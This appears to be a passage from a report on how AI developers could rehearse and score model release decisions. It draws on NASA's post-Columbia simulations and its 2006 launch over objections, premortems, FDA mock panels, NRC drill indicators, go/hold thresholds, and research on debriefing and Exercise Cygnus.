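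The task group confirmed only that NASA had expanded its training programme to include the kinds of scenario the recommendation called for. It did not measure whether the managers now made better decisions, and had no earlier measurements to compare them with.

Seven of the panel's 26 members, including a former astronaut, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, a former undersecretary of the Navy and an expert on nuclear safety, added a much harsher account. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they accepted that the improvements were real but found weak leadership and a lack of rigour throughout the effort to fly again. Some of their evidence came from the simulations, where the attitude of "We've seen this before" had appeared more than once. Managers had used the same reasoning about foam before Columbia. The seven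 also wrote that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening." They thought that encouraging people to speak up had changed little because rank and strength of personality still often settled the outcome.

Their best examples come from real reviews held in the same months as the simulations. At one in February 2005, a senior manager said that it no longer mattered whether any given item had its certification. Nobody objected, although he was not the most senior person there. Another review in April used the ratio of the damage the shuttle could withstand to the damage that debris was likely to do. Under the rules, any part of the tank with a ratio below 1.5 had to go into the worse of two risk categories. One part scored 1.1, but some people argued that they understood the problem well enough to put it in the better category anyway. The programme's managers then announced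 that 1.5 had only ever been a guideline. An AI developer with a capability threshold could quickly do the same thing. This would make a good scenario, because observers could see whether anyone points out that the group is changing its rule after seeing the score.

The task group's leaders, the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, defended NASA. Harwood (2005) reported in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that they stressed the seven were speaking for themselves, and that Covey compared the process to making sausages, which some people find uglier than others. Another member, a retired general who had run the Kennedy Space Center, wrote that the end result was what counted. The disagreement is partly about standards, since nobody disputed that NASA had completed most of the work. But the seven had watched how managers behaved outside simulations, and any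 judgement of the training has to take that into account.

Discovery launched on mission STS-114 on 26 July 2005. The tank shed large pieces of foam again, but at a point in the climb where they posed little risk. In orbit, the management team learned that two strips of filler were sticking out between the tiles on the shuttle's belly, and it sent an astronaut outside to remove them. NASA believed the team's performance "bore out the success of the improved training program". The decision contrasts with the assumption in 2003 that nothing could be done. However, NASA was judging its own training, and the team also had cameras and inspection equipment that Ham's team had lacked.

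### The 2006 launch over recorded objections

Before the next flight, STS-121, engineers removed the part of the tank that had shed the largest piece of foam in 2005, but they did not redesign some smaller foam structures called ice/frost ramps. At a two-day flight readiness review in June 2006, NASA formally classed these as "probable/catastrophic". Hale, who by then ran the shuttle programme, had a direct role in setting this rating. Harwood (2006), in *Hale says no pressure due to 2010 shuttle deadline*, reported that Hale mainly wanted to ensure the issue got enough attention.

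Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted against launching until engineers had redesigned the ramps. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them and set the launch for 1 July (Spaceflight Now, *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections*, 2006). He disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating. It was the first shuttle flight with a system NASA had formally placed in its "unacceptable risk" category, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006).

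O'Connor and Scolese put their objections in writing on the certificate that declared the shuttle ready to fly. They added that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because they saw a risk of losing the shuttle but not its crew, who could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) said that Griffin and the review board had heard every engineering position and that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor also voted as he did to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

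NASA handled disagreement much better here than in January 2003. The objectors said exactly what they feared, the person who could accept the risk heard it from them directly, and the record shows who disagreed and why. The evidence that the simulations led to this improvement is weak. The vote took place at a flight readiness review, not one of the meetings the management team had rehearsed. O'Connor and Scolese were two of the most senior officials in the agency, with formal responsibility for safety and engineering, whereas Rocha was an engineer several levels below the people he needed to convince. NASA had also reorganised its safety and engineering offices and had a new administrator. Either of these changes could have produced the same result without the simulations.

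The safe landing does not settle whether Griffin was right, either. Shuttles had shed foam and landed safely many times before Columbia, and managers had wrongly taken this as proof that foam was harmless.

O'Connor and Scolese could accept being overruled because there was a fallback for the crew. The task group had insisted that the managers rehearse using it, and the simulations may have helped here too, since a fallback nobody had worked through would have been a much weaker reason to go ahead. A developer that releases a model over objections often has a fallback as well, such as withdrawing the model if misuse appears. The objectors should ask whether anyone has practised using it.

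### Who has to attend, and who decides when they are away

The people who would accept the risk in a real decision need to attend the rehearsal. At OpenAI that means the chief executive, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Rocha knew his subject and had understood the danger, but he would not go over his managers' heads. A rehearsal with an actor or a friendly deputy playing the boss cannot show whether staff will contradict the real one. The staff who would have to do so need to attend too, including at least one person who did the testing and would not normally be invited.

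Rehearsals can easily leave out leaders above the usual decision-making group. The task group noted that NASA headquarters had new responsibilities after Columbia, including the decision to keep a crew on the space station, and advised it to rehearse them periodically. In an AI company, the equivalent is the board, and at Anthropic also the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board's power to reverse a release is of little use if its members see a safety report for the first time on the night they need to use that power.

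Stand-ins are good enough for roles outside the decision, such as journalists, customers and officials. They are also useful for a first run, because people may speak more freely without the executives there. A company could let deputies work through one scenario, fix whatever goes wrong, and then repeat the exercise with a different scenario and the executives present.

Hale wanted senior managers to stop sending alternates, but NASA also trained at least two people for every core position on the team. These policies are compatible because a deputy who might have to decide when a member is ill or out of reach also needs to rehearse the job. Before a flight, each organisation had to confirm in writing who its team members were and whether they had completed their training. Members had to renew their qualification every year.

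A release rehearsal can test this handover. Ten minutes before the deadline, the facilitator announces that the chief executive is on a flight and unreachable. Observers then watch whether the group knows who takes over, and whether that person makes the decision or tries to guess what the chief executive would have wanted. Many groups will probably discover that they have named a deputy without settling whether the deputy can approve a release or only postpone one. A cautious rule would let a deputy hold a launch but not approve one that somebody on the safety side has objected to. Anyone who wants a delay could then get one by waiting until the chief executive is away, so the rule should also set a deadline for the full group to meet again.

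### How a chair gets people to object

Ham asked for questions on 24 January, but only after she had stated the conclusion herself, the manager giving the briefing had agreed with it, and another manager had told the meeting that the crew had already heard there was nothing to worry about. Anyone who objected would have been contradicting three people. A chair who wants to hear objections has to ask for them before giving an opinion, and will hear more by asking "What would have to be true for this to be dangerous?" than "Any questions?". It also helps to ask people by name, beginning with the most junior.

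NASA's procedures required technical presentations to the management team to cover uncertainties, assumptions and dissenting opinions. The safety office set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns during both simulations and real missions. The team kept one log of its decisions and another of unresolved actions, and displayed both to members. These logs would have made it hard to lose track of the debris, which disappeared from the minutes in 2003. Anonymity is less useful in a small AI safety team, where everyone will know who ran the test that an anonymous complaint is about.

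Hale's most important change was to the burden of proof. The Columbia engineers had to prove there was a problem before anyone would help them investigate it. Hale said the team "must come to an understanding of why it's OK to proceed" whenever a minority disagreed, so the people who wanted to go ahead had to answer the objection on technical grounds. Some NASA veterans warned that the agency would never fly again if it took this approach too far. STS-121 suggests they were too pessimistic, since NASA flew despite a serious objection, but it also shows the limits of Hale's model, because the team didn't reach the consensus he hoped for and Griffin had to choose.

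That makes it worth rehearsing what happens after an objection as well as the objection itself. In a release exercise, the facilitator can privately ask a member of the safety group to hold out against release for a stated reason, and see whether the others answer the reason, wear the person down, or take a vote and move on. The group should end with a written record of the objection, the reply and the name of the person who accepted the risk. A company could also copy the effect of O'Connor's vote with a rule that a written objection from certain roles automatically sends the decision up one level. People could then object knowing that it would have a definite effect, even if they didn't win the argument in the room.

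No simulation can fully reproduce having to keep working with people after delaying their launch, because an objector recruited by the facilitator is only playing a part and everyone forgives them afterwards. This may be one reason the seven task group members saw so little change in ordinary meetings. Staff will probably learn more from how the chief executive treats the first person who delays a real release than from any exercise.

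### The premortem

A premortem draws out objections to a plan without assigning anyone the role of objector. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a group commits to a plan, the leader tells everyone to imagine that they have carried it out and that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The leader then takes one reason from each person in turn until the lists run out, and the group looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the leader has asked everyone to do this, naming a weakness is not disloyal.

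The idea draws on experiments in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), in which people explained events. In hindsight an event is both past and certain, so the experiments varied the two separately. People who treated the outcome as a fact gave more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility, and more of their reasons were specific events. Placing the event in the past or the future made little difference by itself. A facilitator should therefore say "the release has gone wrong" rather than ask "what might go wrong?", because certainty seems to be what helps people find reasons.

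Mitchell and her colleagues looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind they were, but did not test whether the reasons were correct, and a longer list may not include the reason that matters. Klein therefore overstates this research when he cites it as showing that people become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the method itself in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic at a university and divided them into five groups. One group did a premortem, one wrote a general critique, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, and one did no critique. Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group. This is useful if people start out overconfident, as planners often do, but the method will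 lower confidence in good plans too. The experiment did not test whether people made better decisions afterward, and one of its authors had invented the method. Neither study involved executives with a product to launch.

A premortem takes about 15 minutes, so it is still worth trying. In the scenario with the biologist's late email, the facilitator could run one just before asking for a decision: "It is six months from now. We released the model on schedule, and it was a disaster. Write down what happened." The person who received the email may find it easier to mention it here than to interrupt a discussion about the launch. The group should then imagine that it held the model back and came to see this as a serious mistake. Otherwise the exercise produces a long list of reasons against releasing and none against waiting, in a setting where players already lean towards dramatic action. Participants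 should write before anyone speaks, and the chair should read out their own reasons last.

### Mock panels before drug approvals

Drug companies hold rehearsals that look similar but have nearly the opposite purpose. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a new drug, it sometimes calls a public meeting of an advisory committee, a panel of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts. The company presents its evidence, then the panel asks questions and usually votes on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, but an unfavourable one can seriously harm the company.

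Companies therefore prepare for months, often with the help of specialist consultants, and hold one or more mock meetings. They hire outside experts, including former members of real committees, to read the briefing document and question the presenters as harshly as a real panel might. The presenters practise keeping to time, answering in a few sentences and finding the right slide among hundreds of backups. After each session, the company rewrites the weak answers.

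Only the people making the company's case get to practise. The real panel and the FDA officials who will decide take no part. The mock panel may vote, but only to show the company how persuasive it was. The goal is a favourable decision, so if the mock panel finds a serious weakness in the evidence, the company may run another study, or it may look for a better way to talk about the weakness.

An AI company can run this kind of rehearsal without noticing. Suppose the team that built a model practises its presentation to the safety advisory group, with colleagues playing the group and asking difficult questions. The team will get better at presenting, and the company may record the session as a release rehearsal. But the advisory group will have had no practice, and will then face a more polished argument for release.

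Two features of mock panels are worth borrowing for release rehearsals. The first is the use of paid outsiders, who attack a company's case and have no launch of their own to protect. In a rehearsal, they could question the evidence in front of the executives who have to decide. The second is practice at persuasion, which would be more useful to the people who want to stop a launch. The Columbia engineers had a strong argument for taking pictures of the wing, but when a colleague pressed them for reasons, the best they could add was that at least they would know what had happened if something went terribly wrong. Safety staff might have done better if they had practised explaining an uncertain danger to a sceptical executive in two minutes, and if the executive had practised listening.

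## Scoring a rehearsed decision

When a rehearsal ends, organisers usually ask the participants how it went, and people who found it interesting tend to say it went well. Their answers measure only their reactions, the lowest of the usual levels of training evaluation. The 24 January 2003 meeting about Columbia's foam strike might have got good marks from most participants, since it was orderly and ended in agreement. To measure a decision, observers have to agree beforehand on what would count as deciding badly.

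A rehearsed decision should get two scores. The process score covers whether the right people heard the news and whether the group followed the right procedure and finished on time. Observers can check most of this with a clock and a copy of the procedure. The judgement score covers whether the group made the right choice on the evidence it had, which is much harder to establish.

A good process doesn't always lead to the right choice, and a bad one sometimes does. NASA's process before the STS-121 launch in 2006 would have scored well, although the objectors and the administrator never agreed on the right choice. A chief executive who cancels a launch on a hunch, without reading the report, may have made the right choice by a terrible process. If the organisers average the scores for process and choice, both cases could score five out of ten, although one group needs help weighing evidence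 and the other needs to follow its own procedure.

### The nuclear drill indicator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has probably the most developed system for scoring rehearsals. Its Drill and Exercise Performance indicator covers three things that a plant's staff must do early in an accident. They classify the emergency by comparing instrument readings and other conditions with a list of "emergency action levels", notify the state or local authorities, and recommend ways to protect the public, such as evacuation. The score is a percentage covering the previous eight quarters:

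> score = 100 × (timely and accurate classifications, notifications and recommendations) ÷ (all opportunities to make them)

The detailed definitions are in a guideline that the NRC produces jointly with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body. In the edition that applied until the end of 2024, each of these is one opportunity:

- an expected classification, or an upgrade to a more serious class
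- the first notification that the plant has declared an emergency of that class
- the development of a protective recommendation
- the first notification of a recommendation or of a change to it

"Timely" generally means within 15 minutes. If the readings reach an action level at 10:02, the staff should classify the emergency by 10:17, and they then have another 15 minutes to start notifying the authorities. "Accurate" means that the classification or recommendation matches the approved plan for that event, and that the notification form is correct on points such as wind direction and whether radiation is escaping. A small error in wind speed need not count as a failure if it would not lead to the wrong recommendation.

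Some of the rules make cheating harder. The plant must identify in advance which drills will count, and cannot remove an opportunity because it went badly. Real emergencies count too. Plants sometimes declare one and later find grounds to retract the notification, but the NRC has ruled that information learned after the event "has no relevance to the assessment of the opportunities". Any rehearsal should likewise score decisions on what people knew at the time, since otherwise observers will mark people down for bad luck.

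The score puts the plant in one of three bands:

| Score | Band | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or above | Green | The plant corrects its own problems, under routine inspection |
| 70% to just under 90% | White | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Below 70% | Yellow | The NRC takes a direct part in overseeing the corrections |

There is no red band, because NRC staff thought inspectors should be the ones to identify performance that bad. The NRC (2026) tells its resident inspectors that a poor drill need not be a regulatory issue if the plant records the problem and corrects it. The inspectors care more about whether the plant's own critique found every weakness they saw.

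Accuracy under this system means agreement with the plan, so an operator who follows a mistaken plan gets full marks. The indicator mostly measures how well staff follow procedure. It also tests some judgement, because staff have to interpret their instruments, but experts made the hardest judgements years earlier when they wrote the action levels.

### How the NRC chose 90 per cent

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the origin of these bands. Staff reviewed inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and estimated 1,410 opportunities and 51 failures, a success rate of 96 per cent. They counted an opportunity as a success unless inspectors had reported a problem, so the true rate may have been lower.

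They then took the square root of the average success rate as its standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 96 gave roughly 87, which they rounded up to 90. The NRC concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous, and it is the wrong calculation. A plant with one reactor and six crews of operators has about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the scoring period. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the plant's score is √(0.964 × 0.036 ÷ 120), or about 1.7 points. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because failures tend to cluster in the same drill.

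The 90 per cent line is much more lenient than it looks, and it will usually miss a moderate decline in skill. On the same assumptions, a plant whose failure rate had doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 per cent would still score green about nine times out of ten. The line may still be a reasonable guide to when a regulator should step in, and the experts from the NRC, the states and the industry who agreed on it considered it a high standard.

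A plant can also raise its score by holding more drills. With 10 failures in 80 opportunities, it scores 87.5 per cent and falls into the white band, but another 40 successes would raise its score to 91.7 per cent. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that count, but decided against it because it wanted plants in decline to practise more. That makes sense for a regulator trying to improve performance, but it makes performance harder to measure, because two plants with the same score may have very different records.

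The NRC also realised that a plant could send the same small team to every exercise and coach it through "dress rehearsals" before the one that counted. It therefore added a second indicator, the share of people in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the past eight quarters. A plant needs 80 per cent to stay green. The NRC rejected two measures that organisers of rehearsals often report. It considered the number of drill objectives met too subjective and too variable between sites, and it rejected training completion because completing training does not ensure performance.

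### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has kept the indicator but reduced how often outsiders check it. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, a new edition of the guideline took effect on 1 January 2025 and incorporates rulings on matters such as automated notifications. In June 2025, the staff discussed a broader overhaul with the industry. One idea was that some indicators should inform inspections but no longer trigger regulatory action by themselves (Geary, 2025, *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025*).

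The staff soon dropped the wholesale revision and turned to cutting inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed that inspectors check drills and the reported scores every two years instead of every year, and that staff review the indicators one at a time from January 2026. The commissioners approved the inspection changes on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Under the NRC procedure *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, inspectors review every opportunity from real emergencies and evaluated exercises but only a sample from other drills. They still check that the first notification went out within 15 minutes.

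The industry has also drafted its own measures. NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) sets performance objectives with criteria for evaluating drills. The first objective covers repairing the malfunction as well as classifying the emergency, and is assessed at the end of each quarter. A rule the NRC proposed in 2026 would let all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning.

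The NRC has gone further with security exercises, in which a mock force attacks the plant. The commissioners decided that the results should focus on learning and correcting problems, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. The American Nuclear Society reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the revisions would also cut routine security inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. People may admit mistakes more readily when an exercise is about learning, but with less inspection the public will have less independent evidence that a plant could stop an attack.

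### What a near-perfect score can mean

Drill scores have long been high. King reports that every indicator that left the green band from 2015 to 2024 involved sudden disturbances in how a plant was running, which implies that no plant's drill score fell below 90 per cent in that period. In the broader 2025 ratings, which combine indicators with inspection findings, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

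One explanation is that the plants are good at this. King points out that emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s, and that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 per cent. But much of this improvement came from better equipment and maintenance, and it does not show whether staff would classify an unfamiliar accident correctly.

The other explanation is that staff have already seen the same or very similar scenarios. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026) instructs inspectors to check that a scenario differs reasonably from those of the previous two years. If a plant repeats a whole scenario, inspectors look at how the plant avoids "preconditioning" the participants. The resident inspectors' procedure also tells them not to choose drills staged for outside observers, such as an industry audit team, because staff may behave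 differently in them.

Skilled staff and well-coached staff would both score 96 per cent, so the score cannot distinguish between them. An unfamiliar scenario would be more informative, particularly one in which the first readings suggest the wrong class of emergency. If the score dropped sharply, familiarity probably explained much of the earlier result. Organisations that repeat their rehearsals should occasionally include a new kind of case and report that result separately.

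### A rule for choosing between go and hold

A release decision has no list of action levels that gives the right answer, but a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that a release would cause serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of holding back something that would have been harmless. The expected cost of releasing is *pL*. The expected cost of holding is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the hold is needless only if there was no harm to prevent. Holding is therefore better when

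> *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If a harmful release would be 50 times as bad as a needless hold, then *C* is 1, *L* is 50 and the limit is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A group that puts the probability of harm at 5 per cent should hold, even though it believes the release would probably be fine, because the expected loss is 2.5 from releasing and 0.95 from holding.

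In a rehearsal, each participant can write down *p* and the ratio of *L* to *C*. They have to do this before voting, because afterwards they can easily choose numbers that justify their vote. Somebody who writes 5 per cent and 50, then votes to release, has contradicted their own estimates, and observers can record this without knowing the right answer. If they had written 1 per cent with the same ratio, the vote would be consistent, and observers would only have to ask whether 1 per cent was a fair reading of the evidence.

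The rule's biggest assumption is that people can estimate these quantities. If one executive thinks *L* is 10 times *C* and another thinks it is 1,000 times, their limits are 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so they may agree about every test result and still vote differently. The probability, *p*, is just as hard to estimate. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that fewer than 2 per cent of releases cause serious harm, a company would need 149 comparable releases in a row without serious harm. No developer of a new technology has that record, so somebody will have to estimate *p* by judgement.

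The simple version also assumes that holding prevents all the harm. If a competitor is about to release something similar, holding may prevent only half of it, and the limit rises to *C* ÷ (*C* + 0.5*L*), or 3.8 per cent in the example. The simple version also assumes only two options. A restricted release needs its own estimates, and so does a short delay for another test. Such a delay gives up much less than a cancellation but helps only if the test would detect the problem.

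Finally, the calculation treats a 2 per cent chance of losing 50 as equivalent to losing 1 for certain. Many people would want more caution when the loss is irreversible. The limit also depends on whose losses executives count. A company pays most of the cost of a delay, while the public may suffer most of the harm from a bad release. If executives include only lawsuits and lost customers in *L*, the limit will be too high for everyone else.

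### How little a few rehearsals prove

Suppose a group makes the right choice in nine rehearsals out of ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56 per cent to nearly 100. A group that is right only 56 per cent of the time would do at least this well in about one of every 40 sets of ten rehearsals. The result therefore rules out a very poor group but does not distinguish a mediocre one from an excellent one.

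Even with a perfect record, a company needs 29 rehearsals to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 10 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 29. At one rehearsal a quarter, this would take more than seven years, and some of the executives would have left by then. With one failure, the company would need 46 rehearsals in total.

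Comparisons between groups are weak too. One group might get eight of ten cases right and another five, but equally good groups would show a gap at least that large by chance about a third of the time.

The NRC partly avoids this problem by counting small steps. A full-scale drill provides about eight of them, and a plant accumulates 120 in two years. With that many, a score of 96 per cent puts the true success rate between roughly 90 and 99 per cent. A release rehearsal can do the same for its process score by counting each handover, deadline and required notification. Judgement is harder to score this way because an afternoon may contain only one real choice between go and hold. Splitting that choice into eight questions doesn't provide eight independent pieces of evidence, since a group that misreads the main report will probably get most of them wrong.

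Organisers can get more cases by writing short ones. Each executive could read twelve two-page cases alone and record a choice and a probability for each, which might take two hours. This would provide far more evidence about individual judgement than another full rehearsal, but it would not test how executives argue or who stays silent. For a full rehearsal, reporting what happened is more honest than giving a percentage. If nobody knew who could stop the launch, even once, that problem is worth fixing whatever the success rate is.

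### When nobody knows the right answer

In the most useful cases, informed people disagree, so there is no agreed answer to score against. One solution is a panel of outside experts who read exactly what the participants read, up to the same moment, and do not know the outcome. Each expert records a choice, a probability and reasons before talking to the others, because otherwise they may just repeat the most confident member's opinion.

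The organisers should decide in advance how much the experts must agree before observers mark a group's choice. Eight people tossing coins would split at least six to two 29 per cent of the time, but at least seven to one only 7 per cent of the time. If seven of eight experts would hold, a group that releases should have to explain why. If the experts split four to four, observers should not mark the choice, though they can still mark whether the group noticed the evidence that both halves of the panel considered important.

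The people marking the reasoning should not know who said what. They can work from a transcript without names or job titles, so that they do not give the chief executive's argument extra credit. Removing the final decision as well helps, because people tend to find reasoning better when they agree with where it ends up. Two people should mark each transcript separately, and the organisers should check how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

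> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both markers pass 90 per cent of groups, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 84 per cent would therefore give a kappa of only 0.11, which means that the marks depend largely on the marker.

Another approach is to give several teams the same evidence and see whether they reach the same decision. If nine out of ten teams hold the release, two teams picked at random will agree 80 per cent of the time. If six hold it, the figure is 47 per cent, and the outcome depends mostly on which team decides. An organisation can measure agreement without knowing which decision was right, and low agreement would be a good reason to write clearer criteria.

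*Evaluation of the decision-making process within the table-top exercise* (Achatz, Reckziegel and colleagues, 2023) describes a German course for hospital doctors in which 37 small groups received the same 20 imaginary patients, in the same order, after an explosion at a rock concert. The groups had 90 minutes to sort the patients by urgency and treat them with limited staff and operating rooms. On average, they put 74 per cent of patients in the correct category in the first version of the exercise and 77 per cent in the second. Achatz and colleagues took this as evidence that the exercise was stable enough to use for training.

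Accuracy varied widely between patients, which the averages don't show. In the second version, groups were right about 88 per cent of the time on the most urgent patients and 59 per cent on the middle category. Every group sorted some patients correctly, but for one patient with minor injuries, none of the 18 groups chose the category in the answer key. When every team disagrees with the key, organisers should check the key and the wording of the case before they blame the teams. Consistency is also a flawed measure, since the teams could all be making the same mistake.

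Most companies have only one leadership team, so they cannot compare ten. They could form more teams from deputies, former executives or leaders from another division, although differences between those teams' decisions may just reflect differences in experience. A company can also test its own team twice, some months apart, with two disguised versions of one case that differ in a single important fact. In the scenario with the biologist's email, the model might help in 4 attempts out of 30 in one version and 20 out of 30 in the other. Experts may disagree about the right limit, but a team that withholds the model at 4 and releases it at 20 has made a mistake under any limit.

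## Debriefing and turning findings into changes

After observers have assessed a rehearsal, the participants still have to work out why they acted as they did, and the organisation has to make changes in response. The debriefing takes an afternoon or two, and a good deal of research supports it, but the changes can take years. The British and American governments both rehearsed something close to a disaster that later struck them, and both left many of the necessary changes unmade.

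### From the first discussion to the repeat test

Organisers usually hold a "hot" debrief as soon as the exercise ends, while people still remember what they were thinking. The American health agency AHRQ, in *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, advises leaders to recap the main events, ask what went well and what the team could improve, and avoid blaming individuals.

The group then compares what it expected to happen with what did happen, and asks why the two differed. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, puts these questions before any talk of improvements. The comparison works best if the organisers wrote down what they expected in advance. In the scenario with the biologist's late email, they might have expected the person who received it at 16:40 to tell the chair of the advisory group by 16:50. Suppose the log shows that the chair heard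 at 17:25, five minutes after the group had approved the launch. The recipient may have thought the finding too weak to mention, or she may not have known whom to tell. These problems need different remedies, and she is the only person in the room who knows which one occurred.

A "cold" debrief follows a few weeks later. Chambers and colleagues describe it as a chance for people to reflect before they talk again. An executive who defended a choice on the day may be more willing to question it by then. Chambers and colleagues also recommend involving people with the power to make the changes. In one of the studies they reviewed, the participating agencies held a conference and agreed on a joint improvement plan.

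The organisers then write the after-action report. There is no standard form for one: Akhther, Zakaria and Seeger (2026), in *After Action Reviews, Learning Lessons and Post-Crisis Assessment*, found that the reviews organisations wrote about Covid-19 varied in form, structure and content. For a release rehearsal, each entry should let somebody who was not there check whether the change has happened:

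> The member who received the email at 16:40 told nobody until 17:25, because she did not know whom to tell. By 1 March, the head of safety operations will set up a telephone number that reaches the chair and the chief executive at any hour. By 30 April, the board secretary will test it one evening without warning.

The report should describe each change specifically enough that someone can check whether it has been made, which is impossible with a finding like "communication needs to improve." Each change should have one owner with the authority and money to make it, and someone else should decide when it is complete.

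The last step is to repeat the test with a different story that depends on the same fix, so that participants cannot pass just by remembering the email. If the late finding fails to get through again, the item goes back on the list. After the Columbia accident, an outside panel kept asking NASA for a missing simulation until the agency held it, but most organisations have nobody to do this.

### What the research on debriefing measured

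*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 participants or teams. To count as a debrief, a session had to get people to work out lessons for themselves, aim at improvement instead of judgement, discuss specific events, and use more than one source of information. The average effect on performance was 0.67 standard deviations.

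Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25 per cent improvement. The figure matches a gain in percentile rank, not a 25 per cent drop in mistakes. An average person or team with a debrief would do better than about 75 per cent of those without one, instead of 50 per cent. Without three studies that had extremely large effects, the average effect falls to 0.54. Effects were also smaller in studies with objective measures (0.58) than in studies in which somebody rated the performance (1.07).

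A larger meta-analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), found an average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. That average includes outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes as well as task performance, so it is not quite the same measurement.

Both analyses found that debriefs work better when they match whoever has to improve, so a team discussion suits teamwork and an individual session suits one person's skills. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, debriefs about teamwork had an effect of 1.20 on team performance and 0.41 on individual performance. Most of that gap comes from the extreme studies, without which the figures are 0.55 and 0.41.

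The evidence on facilitators conflicts. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur later found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (2026), a small randomised trial, found that teamwork improved in both groups, although people with a facilitator thought their debriefing was more effective. But when a leadership team leads its own review, the chief executive will usually end up running a review of their own conduct. An outside facilitator seems safer until somebody compares the two approaches with executives.

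Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records of the event, such as video, made reviews more effective, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference. A release rehearsal produces emails and a decision log anyway, so using them takes little extra work. Highly structured reviews helped more than loose ones in the military, but the two worked about equally well in healthcare.

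Few of these studies resemble a release decision. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 involved simulated tasks and 28 were medical. The average team had about five members, and the average debrief lasted 18 minutes. QIC-WD's example tasks include resuscitating a simulated newborn, soldiers finding their way across country, and daily production in a factory. The business decision exercises on the same list come closest to a release decision. In most of the others, people can soon see whether they succeeded and then try something similar. Executives who approve a model may not learn for months whether they were right, and their next hard case may look quite different. Without a known right answer, a debrief could leave them more confident in a poor judgement.

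The research therefore supports debriefing executives on who told whom, and when, more strongly than on whether they weighed the evidence well. It is also uncertain how long the benefit lasts. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, which describes an experiment with a fire simulator, calls research on the long-term effects "meager". Even if debriefing improves how a team performs a task, that is weak evidence that an institution will spend money on what the team has learned.

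### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's governments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic. It centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed.

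The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. The main one was that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, nobody mentioned this conclusion. The ministers agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for different kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. They also had officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but the board's work plan, drawn up two months later, omitted all three ideas.

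The board planned to finish its work by early 2018. In August 2017, the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources. From November 2018 the board did not meet for a year, as staff moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The ministers' committee did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had felt reassured because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

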